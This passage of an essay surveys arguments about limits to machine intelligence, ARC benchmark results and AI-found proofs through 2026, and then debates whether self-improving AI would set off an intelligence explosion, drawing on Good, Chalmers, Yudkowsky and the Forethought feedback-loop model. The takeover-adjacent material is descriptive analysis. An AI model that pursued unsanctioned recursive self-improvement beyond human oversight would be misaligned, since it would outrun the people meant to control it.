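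Language models offer a rough check on whether human behaviour is one of the theorem's hard cases. To succeed under the theorem, a program only has to do slightly better than chance. A model of Chinchilla's size typically gives the right next token a probability of about 14%, while a blind guess among tens of thousands of tokens would be right less than 0.01% of the time. If human text were a hard case, even this modest success would be out of reach. Text is only part of human behaviour, and van Rooij and colleagues call current systems "decoys" that fool us into seeing a mind like our own. They may be right about how the systems work inside, but a proof that the systems can't improve would still have to show that human behaviour is a hard case.

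### Brains as complex systems

Jobst Landgrebe, who develops AI systems, and the philosopher Barry Smith make a broader case in their 2022 book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*. They argue that human intelligence is a capacity of a complex system, the brain and body together. Such systems keep producing new kinds of behaviour, respond differently in different contexts and never settle into a stable statistical pattern. Landgrebe and Smith hold that no existing mathematics can model these systems well enough to reproduce what they do, and that a computer can only run mathematical models. They conclude that there will be no machine with general intelligence.

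Landgrebe and Smith's argument matters for scaling because machine learning needs samples that represent what comes later. You can estimate the odds of future throws of a die from past throws, and more throws make the estimate more precise. Landgrebe and Smith think conversation is different because each remark changes what the next one can mean, and people keep inventing words and purposes. If they are right, a larger sample of old conversations would still not represent future ones.

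One can accept most of this argument and still reject its conclusion. Predicting what a particular person will say next Tuesday might well require an impossibly exact model of that person's brain, but a machine doesn't need that prediction to do the person's job. Engineers likewise designed aircraft without simulating birds. Landgrebe and Smith could fairly reply that engineers had a theory of flight and have no comparable theory of intelligence. The lack of a theory makes progress hard to predict, but engineers can still proceed by trial and error.

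Their point about samples is harder to dismiss because it can be tested. If it is right, a trained model should fail in kinds of situations that its training didn't cover. They devoted a chapter to arguing that machines would not master human language, an argument that looks much weaker now than it did in 2022. The best-known tests of how machines handle novelty in general come from the AI researcher François Chollet.

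### Chollet's measure and the ARC tests

In his 2019 paper *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet proposed that intelligence is the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. Skill alone doesn't count, because a developer can buy skill at any one task with enough practice or built-in knowledge. Without its weights and averages, his formula for a learner that has reached a given level of skill is roughly:

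intelligence = difficulty of generalising / (prior knowledge + experience)

Suppose two learners reach the same skill at a new game. Both began with prior knowledge worth 10 made-up units, but one needed experience worth another 10 units and the other needed 1,990. If intelligence is measured as skill divided by the sum of prior knowledge and experience, the denominators are 20 and 2,000. The first learner is therefore a hundred times more intelligent at this task, although an observer watching them play would see no difference.

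Chollet built the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) to test this. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The puzzles assume only basic ideas that people acquire early, such as objects and simple geometry. An average puzzle in the original set takes a person about 30 seconds, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The foundation, which Chollet co-founded, released a harder set called ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025 and a set of small video games called ARC-AGI-3 a year later.

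The games come with no instructions and no stated goal. A player has to work out what the controls do and what counts as winning, and then win. The score compares the number of moves an AI system uses on each level with a baseline from people playing for the first time, so a system that finishes every level but wastes many moves scores badly.

Models grew enormously for years but still struggled with the puzzles. ARC Prize (2024) reported that the best competition score on the original set rose from 33% to 55.5% during 2024. Reasoning models then did much better. By December 2025, the startup Poetiq had reached 75% on the public puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, well above the human level, according to The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025). Progress on the ARC-AGI-3 games was faster still. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on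 ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) put the best verified score at 7.78% in July, and ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* announced near-perfect play in September. Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) reported the latest results, released on December 4.

| Date | Test | System | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | ARC-AGI-1 | Competition winner, by brute-force search | about 20% |
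| 2024 | ARC-AGI-1 | Best competition entry | 55.5% |
| 2025 | ARC-AGI-2 | Competition winner | 24% |
| December 2025 | ARC-AGI-2, public puzzles | Poetiq, using GPT-5.2 | 75% |
| December 2026 | ARC-AGI-2 | Competition winner, Yi-Chia Chen | 91.25% |
| March 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | Best frontier model | below 1% |
| July 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78% |
| September 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7%, or 99.9% with its reasoning kept |
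| December 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% |
| December 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3%, or 100% with its reasoning kept |

The two scores for each Astra model come from different harnesses, the programs that connect a model to the game. The standard harness carries forward only the notes the model writes, while the other also keeps its reasoning from one move to the next. Some of the models' apparent inability to learn came from losing that reasoning. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) showed that GPT-5.6 Sol, with its reasoning retained, solved all six levels of a game in which no frontier model on the official leaderboard had got past the first. Zeng and colleagues got 99% on the public games without changing any model's parameters. Their harness made the models write each game's rules as a program, test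 the program against what happened, and plan with it.

GPT-6 Astra's results have changed the argument, whether or not its reasoning was kept. It used fewer moves than the median human tester on 96% of levels. In April, the foundation had written that machines able to adapt efficiently enough to produce paradigm-shifting innovation were "still well outside our reach". Efficient adaptation on these games came five months later, though whether machines can produce such innovation is a separate question.

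The score still doesn't quite match Chollet's formula, because it counts moves but leaves out the calculation the system does between them. It also leaves out everything the model read before it first saw a game, which the formula would put in the denominator as experience. Chollet tried to solve this by making the tasks so new that earlier experience wouldn't help, but the foundation believes this failed for the first two tests. When the foundation ran Google's Gemini 3 on ARC puzzles, the model's reasoning used ARC's own numbering of the colours, which the prompt hadn't mentioned. The foundation infers from this that ARC data was well represented in the model's training.

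Some much smaller systems may be better evidence of learning efficiency. ARC Prize noted in its 2025 awards that the Tiny Recursive Model, with 7 million parameters, scored about 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2, and that CompressARC scored 20–34% on ARC-AGI-1 with no pretraining. Vakde, in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, trained a small model from scratch in an hour and a half on a single graphics card. By December 2026, a 76-million-parameter model trained from scratch had reached 35.69% on the public ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard. These results are narrow, since each system does only ARC puzzles, but they suggest that systems can learn this kind of skill without vast quantities of text.

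### A child's words and a model's tokens

The gap in experience is widest for language. Researchers estimate that a child hears between 2 and 7 million words a year. The BabyLM challenge, a competition to train language models on about as much language as a child hears, allows 100 million words, which is more than a twelve-year-old is likely to have heard. Llama 3 8B was trained on 15 trillion tokens, or about 11 trillion words, more than 100,000 times the BabyLM limit. A twelve-year-old knows far less than Llama about most subjects, but speaks fluently and can learn the rules of a new card game in a few minutes.

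A child also takes in much more than words. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, estimates that the optic nerves carry about 2 million bytes a second. At that rate, a four-year-old who has been awake for 16,000 hours has received about 1.2 × 10¹⁴ bytes through the eyes, twice the 6 × 10¹³ bytes of text used to train Llama (at about four bytes a token). The essay *What cognitive science can learn from AI* similarly includes the scale and richness of learning experiences among the lessons that AI holds for the study of people. But most of what the eyes send is repetitive, and children born blind learn to talk and reason without any of it, so vision can't account for the whole gap.

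Evolution may have done part of a child's learning in advance. A newborn's brain is the product of hundreds of millions of years of selection, which one could call a very long training run, with childhood as a short final stage. A language model's pretraining would then correspond to evolution, and the fair comparison with a child would be what a trained model learns from its instructions or from a few rounds of a game. GPT-6 Astra does very well on that comparison.

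The human genome is too small for evolution to have stored knowledge in our genes the way training stores it in parameters. It has about 3.1 billion letters, which at two bits each come to roughly 775 megabytes. Llama 3 8B, a small model, takes up 16 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, about twenty times as much. Evolution more likely produced a good way of learning, along with some useful starting assumptions about things like faces and falling objects. That is more like designing a training method than like the training itself. Evolution also can't have prepared us specifically for algebra or programming, which are far too recent.

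If so, brains have a much more efficient way of learning from language than any engineers have found, which is a good reason to doubt that today's methods are the best possible. But it gives little reason to think machines will stay behind, because it shows that a better method exists and that 775 megabytes is enough to specify it.

### What LeCun and Sutskever think scaling lacks

Two of the best-known sceptics of scaling hold roughly this view. LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025, has said for years that scaling up language models will not lead to human-level AI. He often points out that a teenager can learn to drive in about twenty hours. He thinks the models lack a world model, a component that predicts, in simplified form, how a situation will change if you act on it. A system with one could compare the predicted results of different actions and choose the best.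 LeCun left Meta to found a company that builds such systems.

He also argues that small errors ruin long tasks. With one fatal error per hundred steps, a 500-step answer is correct less than 1% of the time. This calculation assumes that errors are independent and that nobody corrects them, and neither has to be true of a model that can check its work. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis was 17 million lines of Lean. With even one uncorrected error per million lines, the chance of a correct proof would have been about 1 in 24 million.

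LeCun's argument about world models is harder to assess. ARC Prize observed that GPT-6 Astra turned unfamiliar games into compact sets of logical rules and invented its own shorthand for tracking the game. That is a world model by any ordinary use of the term, and GPT-6 Astra is a descendant of the language models LeCun criticises. But the games are turn-based and take place on a 64-by-64 grid, unlike traffic, which moves continuously through physical space.

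Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, did as much as anyone to make scaling the industry's strategy. But in a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he called 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling and said the field was returning to an age of research. Training text is finite, and he doubted that another hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything. His main complaint was that models generalise much worse than people. A model may do brilliantly on a hard test, yet introduce a second bug when asked to fix one, then bring back the first when asked to fix the second.

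Sutskever compared two students of competitive programming, one who practises for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique, and another who practises for 100 hours and does nearly as well. Most people would expect the second to have the better career, and he thinks today's models are like the first, only more so. Although he objects to how models are currently trained, he expected a system that learns as well as a human within five to twenty years, and his company exists to build superintelligence.

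### What the proofs of 2026 settle

Mathematics has tested these claims harder than any benchmark. The Riemann hypothesis states that the points where a particular function equals zero all lie on a single line, apart from some well-understood exceptions. These points, called zeros, govern how the prime numbers are spread out. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude had tried and failed to prove the hypothesis, but had raised the proportion of zeros known to lie on the line from at least 41.6% to at least 67.2%. TechSpot reported that the mathematician James Maynard saw "no pathway" from such approaches to the hypothesis. On November 20 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with Claude, which *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He's Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) described that day. The community that maintains Lean certified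 the proof the next day. Maynard may have been right about the methods used in August, but his judgment gave little indication that a proof would come by November.

Recent results refute the claims that AI systems must stay below the best human performance in mathematics and that they can only retrieve and blend what people have already written. The clearer evidence against the second claim comes from an easier problem. Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem* reports that a 23-year-old with no advanced training asked ChatGPT about a conjecture that had defeated experts for 60 years, and ChatGPT found a proof by a method no human had thought of. Human experts still contributed to the biggest results. Alpöge guided the approach to the Riemann hypothesis until Claude pulled ahead near the end, so the proof doesn't show that Claude could have done it alone.

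It also comes from a field that suits the machines. *ARC-AGI-3* had argued that reasoning models can automate any field where they have enough background knowledge and an exact test of correctness. Mathematics has a huge literature, and Lean provides the test. The proofs strongly support that claim, but they don't show how far the same methods will go in fields without an exact test, such as running a company or judging which scientific question deserves ten years of work.

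They settle even less about how efficiently machines learn. Live Science reported in September 2026 that OpenAI used about 10,000 agents working for 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, which adds up to about a century of continuous work. That isn't necessarily wasteful, because generations of mathematicians had spent far more time on the problem without success. A better comparison is how much each had to learn first. Human mathematicians reach the frontier of their field after perhaps twenty years of education and a few thousand books and papers, while a frontier model needs trillions of tokens, so a machine can be superhuman at mathematics and still learn it much less efficiently than people do.

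Many mathematicians object to judging AI by the problems it solves. In September 2026 Terence Tao and 24 other Fields medallists declared in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* that solving famous problems is only a proxy for the field's real goal, which is understanding. Tao's objection was not reflexive, since he had been excited about AI's opportunities that April in Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026). In the same article another Fields medallist, Akshay Venkatesh, worried that mathematicians would lose the direct experience of understanding. After AI found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, an old problem in algebra, Andrew Blumberg of Columbia University made a similar point in Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*. He asked whether you would care if Moses came down from the mountain with a tablet reading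 "Cancer can be cured".

The Riemann proof fits the parable fairly well. Alpöge put its length at more than 250,000 pages, and the headline of TechSpot's *Math's biggest open problem may have fallen to AI* (2026) called it unreadable to humans. Five days after the original, a 76,000-line version appeared that was less than a two-hundredth as long. That version is still long, but the reduction suggests that some of the original's obscurity came from haste.

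The declaration is an argument about what mathematics is for, so it doesn't depend on any limit to machine ability. A machine could understand a proof perfectly even if no human did. The declaration becomes an argument about ability if one adds that machines can find proofs without forming the ideas that make a subject clear and lead to better questions. There is little evidence for or against that claim. The ARC Prize Foundation plans to test a similar one with ARC-AGI-4, due in the first quarter of 2027. Its tasks are meant to require forming new ideas rather than applying known ones.

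## The case that self-improving AI would set off an intelligence explosion

Designing AI systems is mental work, so machines that can find proofs the best mathematicians couldn't may also find better ways to build AI. People who expect an intelligence explosion think that once AI does the designing, recursive self-improvement would speed up rather than die away.

### Good's argument and its gaps

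Good (1959), in *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, a lecture at IBM, predicted an "explosion" once a machine was good enough to design a better one. The version that everyone quotes comes from Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), which defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass any person, however clever, in every intellectual activity. The argument takes only a few lines:

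1. People will build an ultraintelligent machine.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine can therefore design machines even better than itself.
4. Those machines can do the same, so machine intelligence keeps rising and leaves ours far behind.

Good concluded that the first such machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control.

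The third step doesn't quite follow, because a machine could be better than people at designing machines and still be unable to design one better than itself. To fill this gap, the philosopher David Chalmers argues in *The Singularity* (2010) that if people designed the machine, and it is a better designer than they are, it should be able to improve on their best design, which is the machine itself. This assumes that the machine has comparable time and resources, and that a better design exists. The fourth step needs more support, because the improvements might shrink from one machine to the next.

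In 1962 the British scientist B. V. Bowden said on television that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, because it was easier to make human brains in the usual way. Good replied that if engineers could build such a machine, they could probably build an ultraintelligent one for twice the price. The 2022 scaling law makes that look optimistic, since doubling the compute removes only about a tenth of the loss above the floor. This doesn't refute Good, because loss isn't the same as skill, but it suggests that an explosion would need better methods as well as bigger budgets.

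In another respect, Good assumed more than he needed to. Yudkowsky (2013) argues in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* that a machine with far less than ultraintelligence could start the process. A machine that was better than people at AI research could start it even if it was worse at most other things.

### Which premise carries the weight

Chalmers rebuilt the argument using three levels of machine intelligence. AI is at least as intelligent as an average human. AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. AI++, or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. The premises are:

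1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

"Before long" here means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades, so the argument doesn't by itself support predictions of an explosion within months. Chalmers also makes an exception for "defeaters", such as disasters, deliberate prevention and AI systems that aren't disposed to build successors.

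For the first premise, Chalmers argues that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers with foresight should be able to produce it too. Whether the second premise holds depends on how people build the first AI, because some ways of making a mind are hard to improve. Human reproduction creates human-level intelligence, but parents can't improve the process to produce a genius. Similarly, copying a brain neuron by neuron more accurately doesn't make the copy more intelligent than the original. With machine learning, however, engineers can improve the learning algorithm or train for longer, as they have done in scaling AI so far.

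The argument depends most on its third premise. The first AI+, called AI₁, builds AI₂, which exceeds AI₁ in intelligence by at least the same ratio as AI₁ exceeded its makers. AI₂ then builds AI₃, and so on. Each step relies on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, which holds that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems.

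How far self-improvement can go depends on how the gains change from one generation to the next. If every generation is 10% more intelligent than the last, the 49th is more than a hundred times as intelligent as the starting point. If the gains are 10%, then 5%, then 2.5%, halving each time, no generation gets more than about 21% above the starting point. Both sequences begin with the same 10% gain, so seeing an AI improve itself once wouldn't tell us which one we were in.

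Chalmers regards diminishing returns as perhaps the most serious objection of this kind, but he expects gains to grow, if anything. He argues that small differences between human designers seem to produce large differences in what they design. Turing came up with the computer, for example, while an average person would have come up with nothing important. This is thin evidence, because Turing was working in a field that hardly existed, while an AI would be trying to improve systems that thousands of researchers had already worked on. In his 2012 reply to 26 commentaries on the paper, Chalmers said he was mildly disappointed that none of them had concentrated on the proportionality thesis.

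The word "proportionate" is also a problem, because intelligence has no known natural unit. Suppose three successive machines score 100, 110 and 121 on one scale, a steady gain of 10%. On a logarithmic scale, the same machines gain a fixed number of points each time, which is a shrinking percentage. The thesis can therefore be true on one scale and false on another for machines with the same abilities.

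Chalmers avoids having to define general intelligence by focusing on a specific ability that can be used to improve itself, such as programming. If better programmers can write programs that are even better at programming, that ability could explode whether or not anyone can define intelligence. This leaves open which other abilities would improve with it. An AI could become extraordinarily good at programming without becoming much better at making peace between countries. Chalmers thinks the link between programming and other abilities would be strong enough to matter, partly because a system that lacks an ability might still be able to design another system that has it.

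### Reinvesting intelligence

Yudkowsky treats the same problem as a question of returns on investment. An AI puts mental work into improving its algorithms or getting more computing power, and the improvement gives it more capacity for mental work. He calls this cognitive reinvestment. The size of the return determines whether the process dies out or accelerates.

He illustrates it with the first nuclear reactor, which the physicist Enrico Fermi and his team started in Chicago in December 1942. The reaction depends on k, the average number of new neutrons each neutron leads to. If k is 0.9, one neutron leads to 0.9 more, then 0.81, and so on, and the reaction stops after a total of ten, counting the first. If k is above 1, the number of neutrons keeps growing until something stops it.

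For AI, a k well below 1 would mean what Yudkowsky calls an intelligence fizzle, in which each improvement leads only to a smaller one. With k slightly above 1, AI would speed up growth gradually, much as new inventions have always helped the world economy grow. An explosion requires a k well above 1 and a short wait between rounds of improvement.

The wait matters as much as k does. In Fermi's reactor k was 1.0006, and the neutron count doubled every two minutes. It grew that slowly only because about 0.6% of the neutrons came out late. If the immediate neutrons alone had produced the same k, the count would have doubled every tenth of a second.

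Yudkowsky doesn't offer the reactor as evidence that AI would behave the same way. One of his arguments is that farming, science and computers made people far more productive, but nobody could use those gains to get a larger brain or faster neurons. An AI could use its gains to make the equivalent improvements to itself, so growth rates from human history may be a poor guide to how fast it would improve.

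He applies this to Moore's law, the trend of chips improving at a roughly steady rate. Suppose human engineers double the speed of computers every 18 months, and then programs running on those computers take over the engineering. The next doubling takes 18 months, the one after that takes nine, then four and a half, and so on, so infinitely many doublings would fit into 36 months. Physical limits would prevent that. But it would also be odd if a mind running a million times faster than ours, which could do a year's thinking in about 31 seconds, still needed 18 months to design its next chip. Faster thinking wouldn't speed up the work of building the chip, though.

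His other main argument comes from evolution. If intelligence became rapidly harder to improve, each step in human evolution should have taken much longer than the one before. Yet evolution didn't take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as it took to get from the ape-like *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. Evolution works by blind trial and error, so an intelligent designer ought to do better.

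This is weak evidence against a steep rise in difficulty. It compares two steps, and nobody can measure how much intelligence each one added. Yudkowsky acknowledges that the pressure on our ancestors to be intelligent was probably increasing, which could hide a rise in difficulty. There is also a selection effect, because fossils are only studied on planets where evolution produced intelligent life. And fossils don't show how difficulty changes above the human level, where an explosion would take place.

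Yudkowsky concludes from these arguments that a self-improving AI would either get stuck or take off, with only a narrow range in between. This prediction assumes the AI works without outside help. In practice, people and AI improve the next system together, so progress can continue for years even while k for the AI alone is below 1.

### Three loops and their delays

Yudkowsky expected an AI to improve its own code first, because new code doesn't require a new factory. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025), a paper for the Oxford research institute Forethought, gives a more detailed account with three feedback loops. In the software loop, AI improves training methods, data and the ways people use models. In the chip technology loop, it designs better chips, which run better AI. In the chip production loop, AI and robots build more factories and more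 chips.

| Loop | Whose work AI takes over | Main delay | Possible gain in effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Researchers at AI laboratories | About 3 months to train a new model | About 10¹² times |
| Chip technology | Researchers at chip companies and their suppliers | Many months to adapt factories and make new chips | About 10⁶ times |
| Chip production | Everyone who builds and runs chip factories | Years to build a factory | About 10⁵ times on Earth |

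Davidson and colleagues expect AI to take over software research first, because all the work happens on computers and AI laboratories can record their own employees doing it and train models on the recordings. Chip research also happens largely on computers, but much of the knowledge passes from experienced workers to apprentices inside other companies, and many experiments need physical equipment. Automating chip production requires capable robots, an area where AI is progressing more slowly, and involves work all the way back to mining the raw materials.

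Even if AI took over all three kinds of work on the same day, the software loop would pull ahead because its rounds are shorter. Yudkowsky compares an investment that pays back a hundredfold in a year with one that pays 0.1% an hour. With its returns reinvested, the second pays back more than 6,000-fold in a year. An AI or a company in a hurry would therefore look for software improvements until they became scarce before turning to chips.

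Better software alone can greatly improve a machine's performance. The chess computer Deep Blue had a rating of about 2,700 and, by Yudkowsky's figures, ran at 11.8 billion operations per second. The later program Rybka 3 reached 3,202 on an ordinary processor running at 2.4 billion. The two speeds aren't directly comparable, because Deep Blue also had hundreds of chips built specially for chess, but most of Rybka's advantage came from better methods.

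The figures in the table's last column are much less certain than the delays. For software, Davidson and colleagues suppose that the first AI at the level of top human experts takes 10²⁹ FLOP to train. They put human learning at about 10²⁴ FLOP, so matching its efficiency would save a factor of 10⁵. They then guess that software could become another 10⁷ times as efficient as the brain. The first factor is based on the human brain, but there is no comparable example to support the second. In recent years, a thousandfold increase in effective compute has produced roughly one advance as large as that from GPT-3 to GPT-4, so the combined gain of 10¹² would produce about four.

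The case for an explosion also rests on two feedback loops beyond software, chip technology and production. Davidson and colleagues think the software loop is about as likely as not to accelerate by itself, a judgment that depends on how quickly research gets harder. They raise the probability to about 75% with chip technology included and about 90% with all three loops, if regulation, conflict and the like don't interfere. The production loop is the most plausible, because twice as many robots can build about twice as many robots, even without new ideas. It is also the slowest, so an explosion that needed it would begin at roughly the pace of 2020 to 2024 and give people years of warning.

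The delays also limit how sudden a software explosion could be. Bostrom's 2014 book considered a jump from human-level AI to superintelligence in minutes, hours or days. Davidson and colleagues find this very unlikely, because chips are limited and a new model takes months to train. Developers can make some improvements without a full training run, for example by fine-tuning a model or giving it better tools. Epoch AI has estimated that some of these improvements were each worth a 5- to 30-fold increase in training compute. Such improvements might keep progress going between training runs, but developers would eventually run short of them.

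### How many researchers a cluster could run

A company that has just trained an AI that can do research owns enough chips to run many copies of it. The formulas for the compute needed to train and run a model give a rough count, and the model's size cancels out.

Each token takes about three times as much computation in training as in use, so the computation that trained a model on 15 trillion tokens could produce 45 trillion. If training took 90 days, the same cluster could produce those 45 trillion tokens in another 90 days, or about 5.8 million a second. If each copy of the model wrote 50 tokens a second, or roughly 37 words, about fifteen times as fast as people talk, the cluster could run about 116,000 copies at once, day and night.

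The real number would be lower, because chips do less useful work per second when they generate text than when they train a model. At a tenth of the efficiency, the cluster could run about 12,000 copies. The leading laboratories employ thousands of people, so even 12,000 copies would be a large addition if they were as good as the staff.

A different method starts from what current models already do. Milkweed's *Compute as People* estimates that one H100 does as much work in half an hour as a human expert does in an hour, on tasks that models can already complete. Epoch AI puts Anthropic and Amazon's data centre at New Carlisle at about 700,000 H100-equivalents. At Milkweed's rate, that equals 1.4 million experts working around the clock, or nearly six million working 40-hour weeks.

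Davidson and colleagues suppose that training the first AI at top human level takes 10²⁹ FLOP. A future cluster that could do that much computation in three months would run at about 1.3 × 10²² FLOP/s. If each copy of the AI needed 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, Carlsmith's central estimate for the brain, the cluster could run 13 million copies. But an AI that needs 100,000 times as much computation as a person to learn might also need more computation than a brain to run. If each copy needed a hundred times more, the cluster could run 130,000 copies.

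| Chips | Assumption about each copy | Copies running at once |
|---|---|---|
| Cluster that trained on 15 trillion tokens in 90 days | 50 tokens a second, at training efficiency | 116,000 |
| The same cluster | 50 tokens a second, at a tenth of that efficiency | 12,000 |
| New Carlisle | Half an H100-hour per hour of expert work | 1.4 million |
| Cluster for a run of 10²⁹ FLOP in three months | 10¹⁵ FLOP/s | 13 million |
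| The same cluster | 10¹⁷ FLOP/s | 130,000 |

Estimates for whole companies or the whole industry are higher. *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (Denain, Ho and Sevilla, 2025) estimates that OpenAI alone could run tens of millions, though only on a narrow set of tasks. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) estimates that the hardware produced over two years could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents on the most capable current models. The capacity to run agents is also growing faster than the supply of computing power. It rose 4.6-fold in one year while computing capacity rose 2.6-fold, according to *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li).

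These are all counts of workers, and they don't show that the workers could do AI research. If a model can complete nine-tenths of a researcher's tasks, someone still has to do the rest, and a million copies of the model would all get stuck on the same tasks. The counts matter for an explosion only once AI can do nearly all of a researcher's job.

If it can, the owner of a cluster could also run fewer, faster copies, with more chips for each, to solve problems with many steps that must be done in order. Speed helps much less when a researcher has to wait three months for a training run.

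Copies would also spend less time teaching each other, since a new one can start with everything the last one knew. Yudkowsky suspects that groups of people are an inefficient way to combine brainpower. He mentions the chess match in which Garry Kasparov beat "the World", thousands of people who could share their analysis and voted on their moves over the internet.

But copies would also share their mistakes. Human researchers disagree about which ideas are promising, and sometimes the one with the unusual view is right. A hundred thousand copies of one model might all overlook the same idea, so their owner would probably want to train them differently from one another, or at least start them from different assumptions.

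Better software would let this workforce grow without new chips. If the 116,000 copies found a way to run themselves on half the computation, the cluster could hold 232,000, which could then look for the next saving. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* describes the population of digital researchers doubling repeatedly until it reaches some other limit. It cites a March 2025 estimate by Davidson that this would most likely produce three years of AI progress in one year, and could produce ten. The time between doublings would depend on how much harder each new saving was to find and how many chips the researchers had left for experiments.

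## The case that self-improvement would stay gradual

Most people who doubt the intelligence explosion accept that AI will help to build better AI. But they expect progress to depend on things that speed up much less than software does, such as experiments, factories, customers and laws, so AI would keep improving without getting far ahead of everything else. They disagree about how fast this gradual progress would be. Chollet expects it to be roughly linear, while the economist Robin Hanson thinks the whole world economy might one day double in a few months.

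### Chollet on brains, tools and culture

In 2017, two years before he proposed his measure of intelligence, Chollet published an essay called "The impossibility of intelligence explosion". He later softened "impossibility" in the title to "implausibility". The essay argued against the idea of a seed AI, a program slightly better than people at solving problems in general, which redesigns itself repeatedly until it is far beyond us. Yudkowsky, who coined the term "seed AI" in 1998, answered almost line by line in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he helped to found.

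Chollet begins by denying that general intelligence exists. He cites the "no free lunch" theorem, which holds that no problem-solving method beats random guessing on average over all possible problems. He argues that a human brain is specialised in being human and might not last more than a few days in an octopus's body. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson called the theorem trivial and thought that citing it to show anything useful about the limits of AI was "not a promising sign".

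Yudkowsky uses coins to explain what is wrong with it. Suppose you know nothing about a coin's bias and have seen it land heads M times and tails N times. Laplace's rule of succession gives the chance of heads on the next throw as

(M + 1) / (M + N + 2)

After 150 heads and 75 tails, this comes to 151/227, or about two-thirds. A rule that always answers 73% does slightly better if the coin lands heads 73% of the time, but very badly if it lands heads 7% of the time. Laplace's rule soon does well with either coin, so it is more general. People are more general still, because they would notice a coin that kept repeating heads, tails, tails. The theorem covers the case where every sequence is equally likely, and none of these methods helps there, but the world we live in is full of patterns. The theorem doesn't rule out a machine that picks up more of these patterns than we do, and such a machine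 would be more general than us.

Chollet's better argument is that our environment holds us back more than our brains do. Children who grow up without human company don't learn to speak. A gifted person born 10,000 years ago would have known one language with a few thousand words and never seen writing. People with extraordinary IQs mostly lead ordinary lives. He concludes that a superhuman brain living among us would meet the same obstacles.

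Yudkowsky replies that people differ too little to show this. Einstein's brain wasn't a hundred times larger than anyone else's or ten thousand times faster. Someone who studied only the cleverest chimpanzees would have concluded that no primate could reach the Moon. He also cites AlphaGo Zero, a program from Google's DeepMind that taught itself the board game Go in three days, without any human games, and became far better than any human player.

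AlphaGo Zero is good evidence that we shouldn't judge what machines can do by what the best people can do. It is weaker evidence about whether a machine's surroundings limit what it can learn, because Go has a short list of rules and a computer can simulate millions of games against itself. Nobody has a comparable simulator for running a hospital. AI research falls in between, since its experiments run on computers but the big ones take months.

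The essay's other main claim is that most human intelligence is outside our heads, in books, tools, institutions and other people. *The intelligence explosion revisited* (2018), a journal paper on Bostrom's book, makes a similar distinction between intelligence and "techne", a wider ability to solve problems using aids such as technology. No individual has ever built a mind better than their own. Chollet argues that if civilisation as a whole eventually does, the resulting AI will be no more able than any of us to do the same alone.

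But an AI could start with much of human culture. A language model has already trained on a large part of what people have written, and agents use search engines, programming tools and proof checkers much as we do. If its owner could run the tens of thousands of copies that a training cluster has room for, they would be closer to a research community than to a single person. Chollet's point still holds for knowledge that nobody has written down, such as much of what experienced workers know about running a chip factory.

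### Does science advance in a straight line?

Chollet also argues from history, pointing out that many systems already improve themselves. Robots are used to make better robots, and investors reinvest their profits. Science is perhaps the closest to a self-improving AI, and he judges that it advances at a steady rate. By his account, physicists achieved about as much from 1950 to 2000 as from 1900 to 1950, and mathematics moved no faster in 2017 than in 1920. He thinks this happens because some other part of the system always becomes the bottleneck. As knowledge grows, for instance, researchers have to train for longer and specialise more narrowly.

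In *on the impossiblity of intelligence explosion*, the computer scientist Boaz Barak (Boaz, 2017) agrees with parts of the essay but disputes its claim that science progresses linearly. He holds that science has been accelerating because its discoveries help produce more discoveries. Quantum physics, for example, helped engineers build computers, which physicists now use for simulations. Yudkowsky is more willing to accept that scientific progress has recently been linear. He blames bureaucracy and the limits of human brains, which can't hold everything and have to start from nothing with every birth. But he rejects the general claim that self-improving systems grow linearly, because world GDP has grown exponentially.

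GDP growth refutes the general claim, but it gives little support to the case for an explosion. An economy that grows 3% a year doubles about every 23 years, which most people would call gradual.

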